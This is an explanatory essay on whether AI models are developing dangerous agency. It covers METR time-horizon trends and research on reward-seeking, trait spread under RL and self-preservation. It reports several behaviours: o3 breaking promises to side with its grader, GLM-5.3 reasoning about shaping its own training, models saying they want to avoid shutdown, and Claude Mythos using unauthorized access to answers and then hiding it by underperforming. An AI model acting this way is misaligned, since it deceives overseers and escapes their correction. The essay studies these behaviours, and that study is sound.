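| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

METR first estimated that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with more tasks. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new figures fell within the earlier margins of error. The new data made a faster trend hard to dismiss. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the update, puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months for models since 2024, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

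METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, citing The Information for both that figure and Astra's work week. Growth at that pace from 12 hours in February would give about 46 hours in September, which is fairly close to a work week.

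This surprised people who follow the subject for a living. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. She withdrew the forecast seven weeks later, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

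Scale and RL seem to have contributed at different times. *METR Time Horizons* cites an estimate that training computation grew three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as horizons grew on the older trend. This is consistent with scale, helped by better algorithms, causing much of the older growth. The faster growth began around the time companies turned to RL, and the post suggests RL as a likely cause. Its author expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a large share of computing budgets and became more expensive to scale. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, the slowdown hasn't started.

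### What the horizon leaves out

The trend in METR's time horizons is more dependable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. One untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its most capable people, in which case the recorded times for those tasks are too short and even the doubling time could be wrong.

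For AI, going from tasks that take people 3 minutes to tasks that take 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks hardly got harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes. Some of the rapid growth on METR's chart came from models crossing this range, but the growth since early 2025 didn't, because the best models were already beyond it.

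METR had few tasks at the top of the range. When it tested Opus 4.6, only 19 tasks took people longer than 8 hours, and METR had to guess the human time for many of them. The 95% interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also doubts that the measure means much for tasks of several weeks. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among five people, but a year-long project is mostly a collection of shorter jobs. A system that can reliably do 80-hour jobs might therefore make progress on a project of any size by dividing it up and keeping good records. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well could itself take two months.

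The most serious criticism is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Naam extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate for the best models of September. That is 133 times his estimate from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate from Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compares the same models, the ratios are 33 and 41.

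Those ratios probably overstate the problem. Naam derived the METR side of the comparison from an index of benchmark scores rather than from METR's own tests. Real work also includes impossible requests, and if more than a fifth of the long requests are impossible, no model can reach 80% on them. But other evidence also suggests a problem. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

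METR found a similar weakness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. RL is hard to apply to these tasks because no program can check whether the model did well.

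This is good evidence for the skeptic, because an agent that wanted to gain power over people would constantly have to judge things no program can check, such as whom to trust and when to wait. But so far it is evidence of a difference in degree rather than in kind, because the models did produce test designs, although bad ones.

### Goals that hold across settings

A system can work for a week on whatever someone asks without having any goals that outlast the request. The earliest large study of the goals models seem to have was "Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations", published in December 2022 by Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. It relied on models' answers to 154 sets of test questions, which a language model had written. The models tested varied in size, with up to 52 billion parameters.

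Larger models more often said that they wanted to acquire resources and to keep their goals from changing. They also more often repeated users' opinions back to them. Further reinforcement learning on human ratings made models more likely to say that they wouldn't want to be shut down.

The study is mostly of historical interest as evidence about agency. A base model learns to continue text as its author would, and people have written many stories about machines that don't want to be switched off. A larger model may just be better at imitating those machines. To find out whether a model has a goal, researchers have to change something that matters to the goal and see whether the model's behaviour changes in response.

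In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated whether RL teaches a model to do the task or to please the grader, the automatic process that scores its answers. Normally, nobody can tell, because a good grader rewards doing the task. The same problem arose earlier in a video game, where researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

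The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two motives as follows:

1. They took two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on made-up documents that described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.
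4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise. A model that ignores the grader would lean toward whatever it believed OpenAI's leadership wanted, and a model that seeks reward would lean toward the grader.

They used documents rather than an instruction in the prompt because a capable model might recognize the instruction as a test. They then repeated the procedure on copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at two points in an RL run that included no safety training.

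| Version of o3 | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both versions started from the same base model, so more pretraining can't explain the change. Something in the RL made o3 far more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader's preferences, which often appeared explicitly in its chain of thought. Across 14 other coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training, though the strength of the trend varied by test. Sensitivity to other authorities changed comparatively little.

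Højmark and colleagues found an even stronger effect in a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that others had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. Its average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results are the best evidence that ordinary training can produce a goal nobody intended, but they have limits. OpenAI doesn't release models without safety training. Reward-seeking may depend on the setting, so that a model thinks about graders when it writes code but not when it chats. The effect also may not be general. In December, a blogger tried to reproduce the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after RL, and found no such effect (vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Olmo 3 probably went through much less RL than o3, which could explain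 the difference, but so could something peculiar to OpenAI's training.

A grader's approval is also an odd goal for a dangerous agent. The goal is undefined when there is no grader, and nobody knows what the model will do then. Højmark and colleagues regard this as the main danger, because the model would behave well only while it believed something was scoring it.

### Why training spreads a trait

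If RL can increase reward-seeking in one model, it matters whether this was an accident or something that such training tends to do. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the question with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. Let $s$ measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let $w$ be the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. The average level of the trait then changes by

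$$\Delta\bar{s}=\mathrm{Cov}(w,s)+\mathrm{E}[w\,\Delta s]$$

The covariance term measures selection, which makes answers with the trait more or less common. The other term measures changes in how strongly a given answer shows the trait. Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader, and a training step makes those answers 10% more likely and the rest 10% less likely. The covariance is 0.05, so their share rises from 50% to 55%.

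A trait such as mentioning the grader can spread without causing any of the success, as long as it turns up more often in answers that earn a reward. The researchers checked the equation on a model learning grade-school mathematics, using patterns of activity inside the network as traits. They froze part of the network so that only selection could change the averages. A pattern's initial correlation with reward predicted whether it spread or declined over 20 training steps, but the size of the change was harder to predict.

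Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework with more direct consequences for agency. It also divides the change in a trait into separate training pressures, and it predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, will favor strategies that work everywhere. For example, working out what the grader rewards helps in both programming and negotiation, while a habit specific to Python doesn't help in negotiation. Developers vary the training to produce general skills, but this may also select for a general goal.

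In an earlier toy model, from *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training can make thinking about reward dominant even if the model hardly ever does it before RL. The rarer this thinking is at the start, the more variety is needed, and the relationship is nearly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. A toy model leaves out almost everything about a real one, but the result suggests that pretraining determines which ways of thinking occur and how often, while RL determines which of them grow. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes related "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which RL enlarges whatever lead a behavior already has.

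### Self-preservation

The evidence on self-preservation is thinner. In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasons unprompted about how its actions during training will shape future models. In these cases, the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted it to have.

That is a fairly benign thing to protect, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve a bad goal. A model that has learned the wrong goal and knows that training might remove it has a reason to give the answers its trainers want. Training would then leave the goal unchanged, because RL can act only on the model's behaviour.

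For this, a model has to know that it is in training, understand what training does to it and care about the result. Pretraining very likely supplies the understanding, because the web contains many explanations of how RL works. The source of the caring is much less clear, and no published experiment on GLM-5.3 has separated the two. GLM-5.3's reasoning is somewhat better evidence than what Perez and colleagues found in 2022, because it came up during real tasks rather than in answer to a question about shutdown. But the model reasons about the future only occasionally, and such reasoning falls far short of a sustained effort to control it.

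Højmark and colleagues note that their measure can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid modification, because either would follow the grader for as long as the grader had power over it. They also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This shows that the model could hide its actions to finish a task, but nobody has shown that it was protecting a goal beyond the task.

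### Learning on the job

The skeptics still have the better case on this part. A released model can't practice a trade for a year and be changed by the experience, but it can write things down, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Notes may be more useful to a model than they seem. Much of a company's knowledge is in documents, and a new employee who reads them can soon do useful work. But some of what people learn from experience never gets written down, such as a sense of which of two plausible ideas will fail. METR's judgment tasks tested something close to this. Leaving a model to work in an unfamiliar field for several months would help show whether it keeps improving or levels off as its notes accumulate.

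Developers could also keep training a model on the work it does after release. In a sense they already do, since each new version learns from tasks that earlier versions attempted, but this happens every few months instead of every day. Byrnes would say that more frequent updates don't make RL learn the way the brain does. He may be right, but a system that improved only every few months could still be dangerous between updates.

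### METR's judgment of the present risk

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR thought the claim was probably true, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

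METR, an independent evaluator with access to unpublished material, thinks that catastrophe is unlikely, which supports the skeptics about the present. It gives less support to their claim that dangerous agency differs in kind, because METR's conclusion depends on the models' limited ability, not on their being unable to have goals. By METR's own measure, one important ability doubles about every 3.6 months.

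### Whether training can cross the gap

It would nearly refute the claim that dangerous agency differs in kind if a model trained by present methods pursued the same unintended goal in several unrelated settings, including some where it believed nobody was checking, and gave up reward to protect that goal. No one has reported this. The reward-seeking in o3 does not qualify because o3 was pursuing the reward itself, and the break-ins do not qualify because people supplied the goal and it ended with the exercise.

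The skeptic's view that something essential is missing also implies that sensitive measures of coherent goals should stay flat while models learn to do longer and longer tasks. The o3 results count against this, because one such measure rose from 16 to 78 points within a single training run, but the failed replication on Olmo 3 is some evidence for it. A better test would apply the same method to many models with different amounts of pretraining and RL, and to goals other than reward.

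Even if dangerous agency differs in kind from skill, producing it may not take a new idea. In Steinhardt's uranium example, adding more uranium is enough to produce a difference in kind. Ruthenis compares studying language models to preparing for a debate with a human philosopher by studying gorillas. He has a point, since studying gorillas teaches little about people. But a human brain has largely the same parts as a gorilla's and is about three times as large, so the comparison is an awkward example for anyone who thinks a difference in kind requires a new design.

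Whether a system counts as a "new paradigm" is also a matter of degree. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* presents the history of AI as a family tree, running from neural networks in the 1950s through deep learning and the transformer to chain of thought in 2024, and raises the question of how far back the common ancestor of language models and AGI would be. A system that branched off at the transformer would be much less new than one that used no neural networks. Byrnes's view requires a fairly distant ancestor, because he thinks the learning algorithm itself has to change, while Ruthenis's doesn't, because he allows for a slight tweak.

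RL may already be a tweak of this sort. It strengthens behavior that occurs at least occasionally, and the human writing used to pretrain models contains many examples of people who plot, keep secrets and hold on to an ambition for decades. RL can therefore select for short episodes of such behavior. Plans that take months are much harder to select for, because if the model has to get thousands of steps right before it receives any reward, RL will have nothing to strengthen. Training on shorter pieces could get around this, as it did when a model that had practiced combining two invented operations could then combine more. Nobody has yet tested whether training on many short tasks can likewise lead a model to pursue one goal over a long period.
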